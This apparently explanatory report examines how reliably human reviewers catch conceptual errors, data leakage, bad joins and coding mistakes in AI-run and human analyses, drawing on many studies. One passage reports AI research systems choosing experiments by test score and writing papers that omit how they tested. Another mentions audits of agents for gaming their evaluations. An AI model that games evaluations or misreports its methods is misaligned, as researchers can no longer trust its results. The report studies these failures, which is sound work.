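Eight of nine people shown numbered steps noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with four of nine shown both steps and alternatives. The alternatives had mixed effects across the eight tasks. In four tasks, people who saw them found the most flaws by a wide margin, though most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. In three others, people did better with the steps alone. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives in those three tasks were too technical, while the real flaws were simple.

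The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between eight of nine and five of ten about one time in seven. The AI's answers also differed between the two surveys. Asking for numbered steps takes almost no effort, so a laboratory may as well do it, but the case for listing alternatives is weaker.

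Llama 3.1 is also an old model, and a current one would probably test the whole price range. The study is therefore more useful as evidence about readers than about AI. Better models will make fewer mistakes this obvious, but people who miss half of the obvious mistakes are unlikely to catch a larger share of the subtler ones that remain.

### Errors that take knowledge of the data or the question

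Suppose the "readmitted" column in the protein study also counts planned returns, such as appointments for chemotherapy. The proteins might then predict who has cancer, when the researcher wanted to know whose recovery would go badly. A statistician could check every formula without finding this error. To find it, a reviewer has to know how the hospital records planned stays and what the researcher meant by readmission.

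The BMJ reviewers had particular trouble with these broad errors. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, especially those about the study's context. A reviewer can find biased randomisation by reading the methods section carefully, but finding an error of context presumably requires comparing the paper with something outside it.

Even reviewers with the right knowledge can miss errors. In one of Virk and Liu's tasks, the AI looked for the combination of factors that would maximise sales, and it treated the number of times people saw a competitor's online adverts as a factor the company could adjust. The AI also kept every factor within its past range, and no participant objected that a company can spend more on advertising than it has before. In a task about sudden peaks in sales, the AI ignored the season, and most participants missed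 that too.

People who work in marketing know about holidays and advertising budgets. Virk and Liu think the difficulty was applying that knowledge inside an unfamiliar technical argument. If they are right, it may help to ask experts what they think affects the outcome before showing them the analysis. A marketing manager who has just written down what makes sales jump in December will probably notice if the AI's answer doesn't mention it. Virk and Liu didn't test this, but asking takes only a few minutes.

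*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used reviewers who knew both the methods and the question. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one question per agent. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce its own paper. An original author then reviewed each agent's paper as if for a leading conference. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

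One question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for changes in new data that make the model less accurate, using something special about how such models work. It tried several signals from inside the model, but none worked well. It concluded that no such signal could help and proposed an alarm based only on the model's output.

The other question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent picked five traits, including formality, cheerfulness and verbosity. It trained models to express these traits, then measured how strongly the models expressed each one.

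The table lists some of the faults the reviewers named. The reviewers didn't sort these faults by the knowledge involved, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Fault | What it took to find |
|---|---|
| A few failed signals became a claim that no signal can work | General logic |
| The main text and the appendix describe different alarms | Close reading |
| The trait score counted words typical of each trait, after training on text full of such words | General knowledge of measurement |
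| The five traits had no principled basis, such as an established personality scale | Some knowledge of personality research |
| No comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions | Experience with this type of experiment |
| The proposed alarm repeated two earlier methods | The literature on this exact problem |
| Small, homemade training sets probably explain why harmful behaviour never appeared | Knowing how hard that behaviour is to produce |

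A careful reader from outside the field could see several of these faults. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers also raised the hand-picked traits, the circular word count and the general claim drawn from a few failed signals. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight, whereas the experts knew which ones were fatal to the paper.

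Reviewers needed more specific knowledge to catch the faults at the bottom of the table. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, could name the earlier methods that the alarm repeated. He also knew from his own work that the internal signals don't help, so he could reject the agent's argument and still agree that those particular signals fail. A general statistician would have had trouble separating those two judgments. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, knew that the harmful behaviour the agent had failed to produce is finicky. Someone without that experience could have taken the same result as evidence that the trained models were safe.

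Even expert reviewers couldn't always tell how the agent had produced a result. Nguyen rated his confidence 5 out of 5, but he had to ask which of two alarms had produced one of the tables, because the agent's text and appendix disagreed. Only the code could show which alarm was used, and a reviewer of an AI-run analysis should check the code when the write-up contradicts itself instead of guessing.

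These two reviews support only limited generalisation. Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had spent months on their own answers. Africa remarked in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests he was partly comparing it with his own approach. Nobody had listed the faults in advance, so a detection rate can't be calculated, and the reviewers may have missed other errors.

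### How far to rely on subject experts

Subject experts can plausibly be relied on to tell when an analysis is bad, as Nguyen and Africa did without difficulty, but they can't be relied on to find most of its conceptual errors. BMJ reviewers, who were also experts, found about three in ten errors. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, but repairing an AI-run analysis requires a nearly complete list of its errors.

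Some evidence also casts doubt on reviewers' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. The agents' papers may have been easy to judge because they were so weak. A competent analysis with one serious conceptual error is harder to judge, and such analyses will probably become the usual case as AI systems improve.

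The reviewer's field of expertise also matters. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that a background in statistics or epidemiology predicts higher ratings from editors for the quality of a review. These ratings don't measure how many errors a reviewer finds, but more direct evidence supports the same conclusion. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found two randomised trials that added a reviewer with statistical expertise, and the addition had favourable effects on the final manuscript in both. Both trials took place at the same journal, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The same paper found little evidence that training or checklists help.

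A statistician is therefore probably a better choice than a second clinician for catching an error that breaks a general rule, such as the repeat admissions. The clinician may be the only person who could find the error with the planned returns, although the marketing study suggests that many clinicians would miss it. If the analysis matters, it makes sense to have both a statistician and a clinician review it.

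In an invented example, a statistician catches 60% of the errors that break a general rule and 15% of those that require local knowledge to spot, while a clinician catches 25% and 50%. If reviewers miss errors independently, two statisticians would catch 84% of the first kind and 28% of the second, while a statistician and a clinician would catch 70% and 58%. With equal numbers of both kinds, the mixed pair would find 64% of all the errors and the two statisticians would find 56%. The two statisticians would find more only if more than about two thirds of the errors broke general rules.

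## Finding data leakage

The AI in the protein study uses all 400 patients to pick the most promising proteins, and then sets some of those patients aside to test its model. The test patients are meant to represent people the hospital hasn't treated yet. But the AI has already used the test patients' outcomes to choose the proteins, so the test makes the model look more accurate than it is.

Suppose the hospital measured 1,000 proteins and none of them is related to readmission. Among 400 patients, some proteins will still look related to it by chance. If the AI keeps the 20 that look most related, those chance patterns will also show up in the test patients, because they were among the 400. By a rough calculation, if half the patients are readmitted, a simple model using those 20 proteins would be right about nearly 70% of the test patients but only half of any new ones.

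### Finding patterns in random numbers

The standard textbook demonstration is more extreme. It uses 50 samples in two equal groups and 5,000 predictors that are random numbers, so any model's true error rate is 50%. The analyst keeps the 100 predictors that correlate best with the group across all 50 samples, then estimates the model's error by cross-validation. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the samples into parts, trains the model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. Over 50 repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of predictors, the cross-validated error averaged 3%.

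With 50 samples, about 100 of the 5,000 random predictors will have a correlation of 0.29 or more with the group by chance, and the analyst keeps these. Their correlation averaged about 0.28 in ten of the original samples, but would average about zero in ten samples that weren't used to choose them. The analyst can avoid this error by choosing the predictors again in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training samples.

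With a single split, the faulty and correct versions of the protein script differ in the order of two lines and in which patients the selection step uses:

```python
# Faulty: choose proteins using every patient, then split
selector = SelectKBest(k=20).fit(X, y)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)

# Correct: split, then choose proteins using training patients only
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
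selector = SelectKBest(k=20).fit(X_train, y_train)
```

Here `X` holds the protein measurements and `y` the outcomes, and the rest of the script can be identical. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the faulty order on 200 samples with 10,000 random predictors. The script keeps 25 predictors and reports an accuracy of 76%, although the model can do no better than guess.

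### Other forms of leakage

Steps that prepare the data can also cause leakage, such as scaling the measurements or filling gaps with an average over all patients. According to *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage in biomedical research, people often treat these steps as preliminary data cleaning when they are part of the model. The harm they do varies. A common rule allows steps that ignore the outcome, such as keeping the proteins that vary most, though *bioLeak* cites work showing that even these can bias the result. When Yang and colleagues experimented with real scripts, leakage often made little or no difference to accuracy. A reviewer should therefore worry most about steps that use the outcome.

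Leakage also occurs when the same person is in both the training and test data. If every patient in the protein study has two admissions and the AI randomly assigns 80% of the admissions to training, about 80% of the test admissions belong to a patient whose other admission is in the training data. The model can then do well on the test by recognising patients. The faulty join causes the same problem, because a patient's duplicated rows can end up in both sets. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) explains that in leukaemia research, a model can learn how one patient's cells were stained instead of what diseased cells look like.

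The usual fix is to split by patient, but a script can appear to do this and still leak. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes a study that used language models to score 21 recordings of medical visits by 19 patients. When the researchers chose worked examples for the model's prompt, they excluded the recording being scored but not any other recording of the same patient. This affected three of the 21 recordings. Stored earlier predictions also carried information about the test patient into training in three of 19 rounds.

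Leakage also occurs when a variable encodes the outcome. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts yearly salary from data that include monthly salary. Medical cases are harder to recognise. *LeakBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build clinical models, counts length of stay, procedures and laboratory results from the whole stay as leaks if the model has to predict around the time of admission. Adding such variables raised one model's score from 0.242 to 0.444 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the same variables would be legitimate if the hospital wanted the prediction at discharge, so reviewers can't tell from the code alone whether a variable leaks. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage by the time of the prediction, the people it is for and its intended use.

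Future data can leak into predictions about the past in the same way. Suppose the protein study covers 2022 to 2025 and the AI splits the admissions at random. The model then learns from patients treated in 2025 and predicts outcomes from 2022. If the hospital changed its discharge rules in between, the training data includes the effects of the new rules, which would not be available in real use. Training on the earlier years and testing on the last one avoids this.

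Finally, an AI can use the test data too often. If it tries 20 useless models on 80 test patients and reports the best, the reported accuracy will be about 60% on average, assuming that half the patients come back and the models' results are independent. Each model was tested properly, but the AI used the test results to choose between them.

### Why leakage is easy to overlook

Choosing the proteins before setting aside the test patients is a conceptual error, but a reviewer who reads only the plan may miss it. The sentence "We selected the most predictive proteins and tested the model on held-out patients" describes both the faulty script and the correct one. A reviewer who looks for mechanical errors may also miss it, because each line of code does what it should. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know that test data must not be used to choose the proteins, and trace which patients'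 data the selection step uses.

Reviewers may have to trace the data through a lot of code to find leakage. In the scripts Yang and colleagues studied, the step that caused preprocessing leakage was on average 293 lines from the place where the model used the training data. Programming libraries offer a safeguard called a "pipeline", which applies each preparation step to the training data first, but 18.1% of the scripts that used pipelines still had preprocessing leakage. Some applied the pipeline to only part of the preparation, and others used it wrongly.

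The result also gives no warning, because leakage produces the high accuracy that the researcher was hoping for.

A statistician who has the code can find the early selection of proteins, but the clinician is more likely to know when staff record a variable that encodes the outcome.

### How often people find it

The best-known evidence that reviewers miss leakage comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2023). *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* collected reviews and case studies that had found leakage in research using machine learning, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers.

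The list also gives the number of papers examined for 20 of its 41 sources. Together, these 20 sources examined 1,014 papers and found problems in 560, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% in a review of brain-imaging studies to 100% in a review of satellite imaging. The list includes only sources that found leakage, so 55% is not an estimate for research in general.

A count of published papers with leakage can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many leaky papers reviewers stopped before publication. With a count of 560, reviewers would have caught half of the leaky papers if they had stopped another 560, but only about a tenth if they had stopped 60. The count also leaves out published leaks that nobody has discovered.

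Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses in four papers on predicting civil war that compared complex models with logistic regression, a much older method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and in another they had used variables that were proxies for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantively better than logistic regression. They say none of the errors could have been found by reading the papers, so a laboratory that gives its reviewers only the AI's summary can expect even skilled reviewers to miss leakage.

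Yang and colleagues ran an automatic detector on the code in 107,603 public notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and notes. The detector flagged leakage in 29.6% of them. The table shows how this rate varied.

| Notebooks on GitHub | Preparation steps | Overlapping data | Repeated testing | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
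| Tutorials | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| Student assignments | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

About a fifth of the popular notebooks had a flagged leak, although many people had probably seen them, since they come from projects with at least ten stars. But most of these readers were presumably not checking the code, and some may have noticed the leak without reporting it. The detector also covers only three forms of leakage. It leaves out variables that encode the outcome and splits made without accounting for links between rows, because finding these requires knowing what the data mean.

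To test the detector, one of the researchers searched 100 notebooks for leakage by hand. Where the researcher and the detector disagreed, a second researcher, a trained data scientist, helped decide which was right, and they corrected the first researcher's label for seven notebooks. In the end, they found leakage in 40 of the 100. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the seven corrections were leaks that the first researcher had missed. Even if all seven were, the first researcher had caught 33 of the 40, or 83%, though any leaks that both the researcher and the detector missed would lower that figure. The first researcher was writing a paper on leakage and looking for nothing else, so a reviewer who has to check a whole analysis will probably do worse.

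No published experiment appears to have planted leakage in analyses and measured how many people found it. The closest studies tested software. AlOmar and colleagues gave eight people an hour's tutorial on leakage and asked them to try a detection tool on files that contained leakage. Most said afterward that they were satisfied. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) did much the same with three students. Neither study measured what people could find without the tool.

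The rate at which human reviewers detect leakage is unknown. Peer reviewers found about three in ten of the errors planted in papers on medical trials, but those errors were of other kinds, so the figure is a rough comparison at best. A laboratory that wants to measure the rate will have to plant leaks itself. It should include several forms, because a reviewer who always checks at what point in the analysis the data were split may never ask when the hospital recorded a variable.

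### Leakage in AI-run analyses

*MLE-STAR* (2025), which presents an AI agent that builds machine-learning models, reports that scripts written by language models sometimes use test data improperly when preparing the training data. The agent includes a checker that extracts the data-preparation code, looks for leakage and rewrites the code if necessary. Because the checker examines only that code, it presumably misses leaks elsewhere, such as those from repeated testing on the same data.

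In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, would train on test data. They gave the systems an invented classification task and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a perfect model should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data.

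Neither system did so in any of its runs. Some scores exceeded the limit, but Luo and colleagues read the code and found that this happened because the systems had tested their models on part of the data, or on new data they had made up. Some of the finished papers didn't mention this.

Both systems used the test results to decide which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from a project and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The systems still tended to choose experiments with high test scores. This is the same problem as picking the best of 20 models. Because it was part of how the systems worked, it could affect every project they ran.

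The paper also tested how the available material affects an AI auditor's ability to detect four kinds of flaw, including leakage. When the auditor had only the finished paper, its verdicts were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When it also had the logs and code, they were right 74% of the time. Human reviewers might do better or worse, but they would lack the same information if they had only the finished paper.

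More recent results are mixed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had three AI auditors examine 40 runs by recent agents for signs that the agent had gamed its evaluation. The auditors flagged none, and people who checked 15 of the study's audit reports agreed with every verdict. But such an audit could reasonably pass an agent that caused leakage by accident, for example by scaling all its data before the split. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists used AI auditors to inspect the records of AI-run research, and in one case this prevented leakage from the test set. Neither paper shows how often current systems cause leakage in ordinary analyses.

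### Testing for leakage without reading every line

A reviewer can turn the textbook demonstration into a test by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes among the patients and rerunning the whole script each time, including the choice of proteins. Without leakage, the average accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. In the example with 1,000 useless proteins, it would stay near 70%, which would reveal the leak even if nobody had found the line of code responsible.

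If patients have several admissions, the reviewer should keep each patient's outcomes together when shuffling. Otherwise, the shuffle also breaks the link between a patient's outcomes, which lets the model predict better by recognising the patient. *Model validation in machine learning* suggests a more direct check for this form of leakage, in which the reviewer splits the data once by row and once by patient, and suspects leakage if the split by row gives much better results.

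Shuffling the outcomes can't expose a variable that encodes the outcome, because it breaks the connection between the two, and accuracy falls to chance as it would in a sound analysis. To find this kind of leakage, a reviewer has to check when each variable's value became known. Hundreds of proteins measured from one blood sample share a single date, so the reviewer can concentrate on the few variables that come from the admission records.

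A laboratory can prevent several forms of leakage by never giving the AI the final test data. Yang and colleagues recommend this for companies that pay someone else to build a model, and it works equally well for AI-run analyses. The researcher could hold back 100 of the 400 patients, give the AI unrestricted use of the other 300, and then run the finished model once on the 100. If the model is right about 70 of them, the 95% interval is roughly 61% to 79%, which rules out guessing.

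Whoever splits the data has to keep all of a patient's admissions on the same side, and shouldn't tell the AI its score and let it try again. Even then, this test won't catch a variable that encodes the outcome, because the 100 patients' records contain that variable too.

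## Checking how the data were read, filtered and joined

The AI in the protein study has to join a table of blood measurements to a table of admission records by patient number. Suppose the laboratory repeated any test that gave an unusually high reading and kept every result. A patient tested three times then has three rows in the measurement table, and the join attaches a copy of that patient's admission record to each one.

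With six patients, each admitted once, the joined table might look like this. The laboratory tested patient A three times and the others once.

| Row | Patient | Blood test | Protein level | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First | High | Yes |
| 2 | A | Second | High | Yes |
| 3 | A | Third | High | Yes |
| 4 | B | First | High | No |
| 5 | C | First | High | No |
| 6 | D | First | Low | Yes |
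| 7 | E | First | Low | No |
| 8 | F | First | Low | No |

Six admissions have become eight rows, and the two extra rows change the answer:

| | Counting patients | Counting rows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| High protein, readmitted | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Low protein, readmitted | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Difference | 0 points | 27 points |

Every value in the joined table is correct, so a reviewer who compares single rows with the original records will find nothing wrong.

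The same thing can happen in a full-size dataset. Suppose the join turns 400 patients into 431 rows. Half the patients have a high protein level, and 60 of the 200 in each group are readmitted, so the protein makes no difference. In the worst case, all 31 extra rows belong to high-protein patients who were readmitted. That group then has 91 readmissions in 231 rows, or 39%, against 30% in the other group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 18.3 percentage points, and the AI reports that the protein predicts readmission. If the extra rows were spread evenly over all the patients, the rates would hardly change and the interval would be only about 4% too narrow.

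A reviewer can catch the error by comparing the number of rows in the joined table with the number of patients, because the question is about patients. In the small example, comparing the joined table with the protein table would not reveal the error, because both have eight rows.

Even that comparison can fail, because repeated rows for some patients can offset the loss of others. If patient *i* has *a*ᵢ rows in one table and *b*ᵢ in the other, a join that keeps only matches produces Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ rows, and a patient who is missing from either table adds none. If patients E and F had no blood measurements, the joined table would have six rows, matching the six admissions, but only four patients would be left, and half the rows would belong to patient A. It is safer to count the distinct patients as well as the rows.

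In pandas, a widely used Python library for handling tables, one extra setting makes a bad join stop with an error:

```python
# Stops if any patient has more than one row in either table
data = admissions.merge(proteins, on="patient_id", validate="one_to_one")
```

The setting doesn't report patients who drop out of the join, so the reviewer still has to count them.

### What analysts notice in AI-run analyses

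In a study by Gu and colleagues, 22 analysts had to find errors that an AI had made on its own when reading, filtering and counting real data. The researchers gave 660 questions about 70 datasets to GPT-4 and picked 50 of the more complex ones that it got wrong. They then gave these 50 to Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that ran the code it wrote, and it got 22 wrong. The study used some of these failures, chosen to cover misread columns, misunderstood questions and bad calculations, along with two correct analyses.

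Each analyst had about 40 minutes and reviewed between one and four analyses, for a total of 52 reviews. The appendix lists the steps of every review, including whether the analyst noticed something that might make the result wrong. The last column of the table counts how often they did.

| Task | What the AI got wrong | Reviews in which the analyst noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Products returned | Counted units, not distinct products | 2 of 4 |
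| Top-rated Nivea products | Left out the brand "Nivea Men" | 4 of 4 |
| Bollywood films with the best return | Kept rows with bad budget figures | 4 of 5 |
| Flights into the busiest city | Filtered in the wrong order and counted bookings, not flights | 4 of 5 |
| Cheapest time of day to fly | Compared the lowest fares, not the average fares | 3 of 6 |
| Hotels that fell in a ranking | Read a yes-or-no column named "2021" as the rank in 2021 | 5 of 6 |
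| Shows by language and genre | Calculated the percentages in the wrong direction | 2 of 5 |
| Best-selling television frequencies | Ignored correct values stored in other columns | 4 of 4 |
| Price of gourmet food against drinks | Nothing | 3 of 5 |
| Actor and director who worked together most | Nothing | 3 of 8 |

Analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 reviews of faulty analyses (72%) and in 6 of the 13 reviews of correct ones (46%). These are not detection and false alarm rates, because the problem an analyst noticed may not have been the real error, and some analysts may have reached the right verdict without a separate moment of noticing. The appendix also uses the same mark for confirming an error and ruling one out, so readers can't work out from it how many verdicts were right.

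Analysts may still be more likely to notice a problem when the AI mishandles data than when it calculates the wrong quantity. In the four tasks where the AI misread, badly filtered or overlooked data (Nivea, films, hotels and televisions), analysts noticed a possible problem in 17 of 19 reviews. In the three where it calculated the wrong quantity (returned products, fares and percentages), they noticed one in 7 of 15. The flight task had both kinds of error.

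One likely reason is that misread data often leave something visibly odd. An analyst who saw *Jurassic World* in the results knew that it isn't a Bollywood film, and another found "Nivea Men" while looking through the product table. In the hotel task, the AI had also stated its assumption that the "2021" column held the rank. Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. A wrong quantity can leave nothing odd to notice, because the lowest fare looks as reasonable as the average fare. But the tasks were grouped this way after the results were known, and they may have differed in difficulty for other reasons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

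A sensible check can easily go wrong. One analyst planned to check whether the percentages added up to 100. They did, but across the languages within each genre, when they should have done so across the genres for each language. The AI's version fits the wording of its prompt and was wrong only according to the fuller description of the goal that the analysts had.

### Starting with the procedure

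In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analyst began by working out what the AI had done, usually with some help from the tables. There were 31 occasions when analysts had noticed a problem but not yet reached a verdict, and on 17 of them they turned mainly to the data. In 13 of those 17, they had been concentrating on the procedure until then.

The others mostly kept studying the procedure, and this can work well. Two analysts saw from the explanation alone that the AI had done the steps of the flight task in the wrong order. Another, who had no experience with Python, planned the actor-and-director analysis in the database language SQL and compared that plan with the AI's steps.

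Looking at the data doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch an error either. In the invented version of the returned-products case, two products came back and the AI answered 5. That would happen if a buyer returned four units of one product and one of another. The filtered table would then have two rows, and anyone who knew that the question was about distinct products could read the correct answer from it.

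One of the four analysts who reviewed the real output accepted the wrong answer. This analyst was a program manager with ten years' experience who worked with data in spreadsheets every day. Starting from the original data, the analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, found that the result table matched, and concluded that the AI was right. The comparison could not have exposed the error, because the expected result came from the same mistaken procedure as the AI's.

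Checking row counts can also produce false alarms. In the correct analysis of actors and directors, an analyst with a background in finance thought the joined table had the wrong number of rows. But a film with two directors and ten actors should produce 20 pairs, so this join should create more rows than there are films. The protein join should not create extra rows, because each patient should appear once. A reviewer therefore has to know what one row stands for to judge whether the row count is right.

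Gu and colleagues made reviewing easier than it usually is. They told the analysts that the AI might be wrong, began with a practice task that contained an error, described every column, removed some columns from the most complicated datasets, and supplied a table for each major step. Reviewers without this help would probably notice less. But the analysts were seeing each dataset for the first time, which put them at a disadvantage to someone who works with the same data every week.

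The study is qualitative, and its AI systems date from 2023. Current systems would avoid many of these errors, though probably not all of those caused by ambiguous questions. The tasks involved only filtering, joining and summarising, so the study can't show how people check a statistical model.

### Errors in published code

Human researchers make data-handling errors too, and *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) shows how many of them get through peer review. Teams re-examined 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. Most teams took part in one-day events, for which three to five researchers from the same field chose an article in advance, and nearly all of these teams kept working afterwards. On average,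 a team worked on its article on 13 different days.

The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles, not counting trivial faults such as a missing software package or a broken file path. The rate was 26% in economics and 16% in political science. Some errors were in how the authors had defined the outcome, the main explanatory variable or the control variables. Others were in the sample, the model or the calculation of uncertainty. Brodeur and colleagues don't say how common each kind was, but they list the most serious cases:

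- large numbers of duplicated observations, which is what the faulty join produces in the protein study
- a treatment variable with the wrong label for many or all of the observations, which does the same sort of damage as the off-by-one error in the readmission labels
- a model with part of an interaction missing, in a design that compares how two groups change over time
- a different model or estimator from the one that the article described

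Not every error changed an article's conclusions, but in the end none of the original authors disputed that the errors existed. According to the supplement by Brodeur and colleagues, authors and teams sometimes disagreed, but only about how much an error mattered.

Peer reviewers had approved all 110 articles, but reviewers in these fields rarely see the data or the code. Someone who reads only the text has almost no way to tell that a model differs from the one described, or to find duplicated observations when the sample size isn't obviously too large. These results, like the counts of leaky papers, can't give a detection rate for peer review, but they show that approval from expert readers is weak evidence that an article is free of such errors. A reviewer who gets only an AI's written summary is in the same position as those readers.

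Running the code isn't enough either. Nine of the 12 journals, which published 92 of the 110 articles, have someone run the authors' code and compare the output with the article. These checkers don't look for coding errors. A script with a faulty join gives the same wrong answer every time, so its output still matches the article. Likewise, a reviewer who reruns an AI's script and gets the same numbers has confirmed that the AI reported its output faithfully, but the output may still be wrong.

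The true share of articles with errors is probably higher than a quarter. Teams may have missed some, and many could not see how the authors had prepared the data. The article gives two figures for the share of papers that came with both raw data and cleaning code, about 30% and about 45%. For the rest, a team might receive a table that the authors had already filtered and joined. The same problem can arise if an AI hands over a cleaned file and the script that fits the model, but not the script that made the file. A reviewer should ask for both scripts and the original data.

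The 110 articles aren't a random sample, since they come from leading journals and disproportionately use public data. Few reviewers have 13 days for such checks, and the results don't show what a reviewer could find in an afternoon. A separate trial compares AI-assisted teams with human ones at this work.

Some teams went further and rewrote the analysis themselves. Of 23 such attempts, 10 gave identical results, 10 showed minor differences and 3 showed major ones. Seven of the teams worked without looking at the original code, and one of those found a major difference. Rewriting an analysis used to take a lot of work, but a laboratory can now have a second AI do it from the question and the raw data, without showing it the first script. If the two versions disagree about the number of patients, the reviewer knows where to start. Agreement doesn't rule out an error, because both versions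 may have misread the same column.

### Whether a surprising result makes people check

If people check their work harder when a result looks wrong, errors that produce the expected answer should go unnoticed more often. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank, who took a data test as part of the application process.

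The test described an invented trial in which some schools adapted their teaching to each pupil's level. Candidates first saw the results of six real trials in which similar programmes had raised test scores by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. They then guessed what the new trial would find, and more than 87% predicted a positive effect in that range.

Each candidate got data from two states and had to estimate the programme's effect in one state and then in the other. One trap in the data was that a score of 99 meant the pupil's score was missing. The file describing the columns explained this. The instructions also gave the true range of the scores, −6 to 6, so checking the highest value in the column would have exposed the problem at once.

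Even a few missing scores can distort the result. Leaving the 99s in shifts the estimated effect by about 99 × (*m*₁ − *m*₀), where *m*₁ is the share of pupils with missing scores in the programme's schools and *m*₀ is the share in the other schools. If the two shares differ by only 15 pupils per 10,000, the estimate shifts by 0.15, which is about as large as the biggest effect in the six real trials.

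Ferman and Finamor arranged the missing scores so that a candidate who overlooked them would get a clearly positive effect in one state and a clearly negative one in the other. The correct answer was close to zero in both. They randomized which state came first, and candidates could not go back until the end. The main analysis covers 788 candidates who had shown in an earlier question that they could run a regression.

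| | Expected result first | Unexpected result first |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate with the 99s left in | +0.15 | −0.16 |
| Second estimate with the 99s left in | −0.16 | +0.15 |
| Found the error at the first estimate | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Found it only at the second estimate | about 2.0% | 0.5% |

Ferman and Finamor had planned to compare the groups at the first estimate, where candidates who faced the unexpected result found the error 1.0 percentage point more often. Chance could easily explain that difference (*p* = 0.61). The researchers later realised that they could also compare the groups at the second estimate, because the group that had first seen the expected result now saw the unexpected one, and vice versa. In that comparison, detection was 1.5 points higher among candidates who faced the unexpected result (*p* = 0.06).

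Combining the two estimates gives a rise of 1.4 percentage points, or 18% of the original 7.8%, with *p* = 0.051. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 2.8 points. Ferman and Finamor had planned a one-sided test, which would roughly halve the *p*-value, but they had not planned to use the second estimate. A surprising result probably makes people slightly more likely to find an error, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

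The experiment is much stronger evidence that surprise doesn't reliably alert people to an error. About nine in ten candidates missed the error whichever result they saw first, and most of those who first got a negative effect had just predicted a positive one. Skill helped only somewhat. Among all candidates whose first result was as expected, 9.6% of those who scored above the median on the opening questions found the error at the first estimate, compared with 3.9% of the rest. The more skilled candidates showed no sign of being less influenced by the result.

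The candidates were checking their own code during a job test. People reviewing someone else's analysis should do better than 8%, because they are looking for errors. But the candidates had opened the data and written the code themselves, while someone reviewing an AI's work may never see a score of 99.

### Errors that give a welcome answer

If reviewers find a share *d*₁ of the errors that produce an expected result and *d*₂ of those that produce an unexpected one, and both kinds are equally common to begin with, the share of surviving errors that support the expected result is

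(1 − *d*₁) / [(1 − *d*₁) + (1 − *d*₂)].

With the experiment's rates of 7.8% and 9.2%, 50.4% of the surviving errors would support what people already believed. The bias is tiny because nearly all errors survive. If reviewers instead found 40% of the errors with expected results and 80% of those with unexpected ones, the share would be 75%. A laboratory whose reviewers check strange results carefully but ordinary ones less so could therefore end up with fewer errors but a stronger bias.

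Ferman and Finamor suspect that researchers also check less when a result supports their hypothesis or would be easier to publish, but they didn't test this. In the protein study, the researcher hopes that the proteins predict readmission. The duplicated join and the early choice of proteins can each make them appear to, while the shifted labels on their own make the proteins look useless. If Ferman and Finamor are right, reviewers will catch the shifted labels more often than the other two errors.

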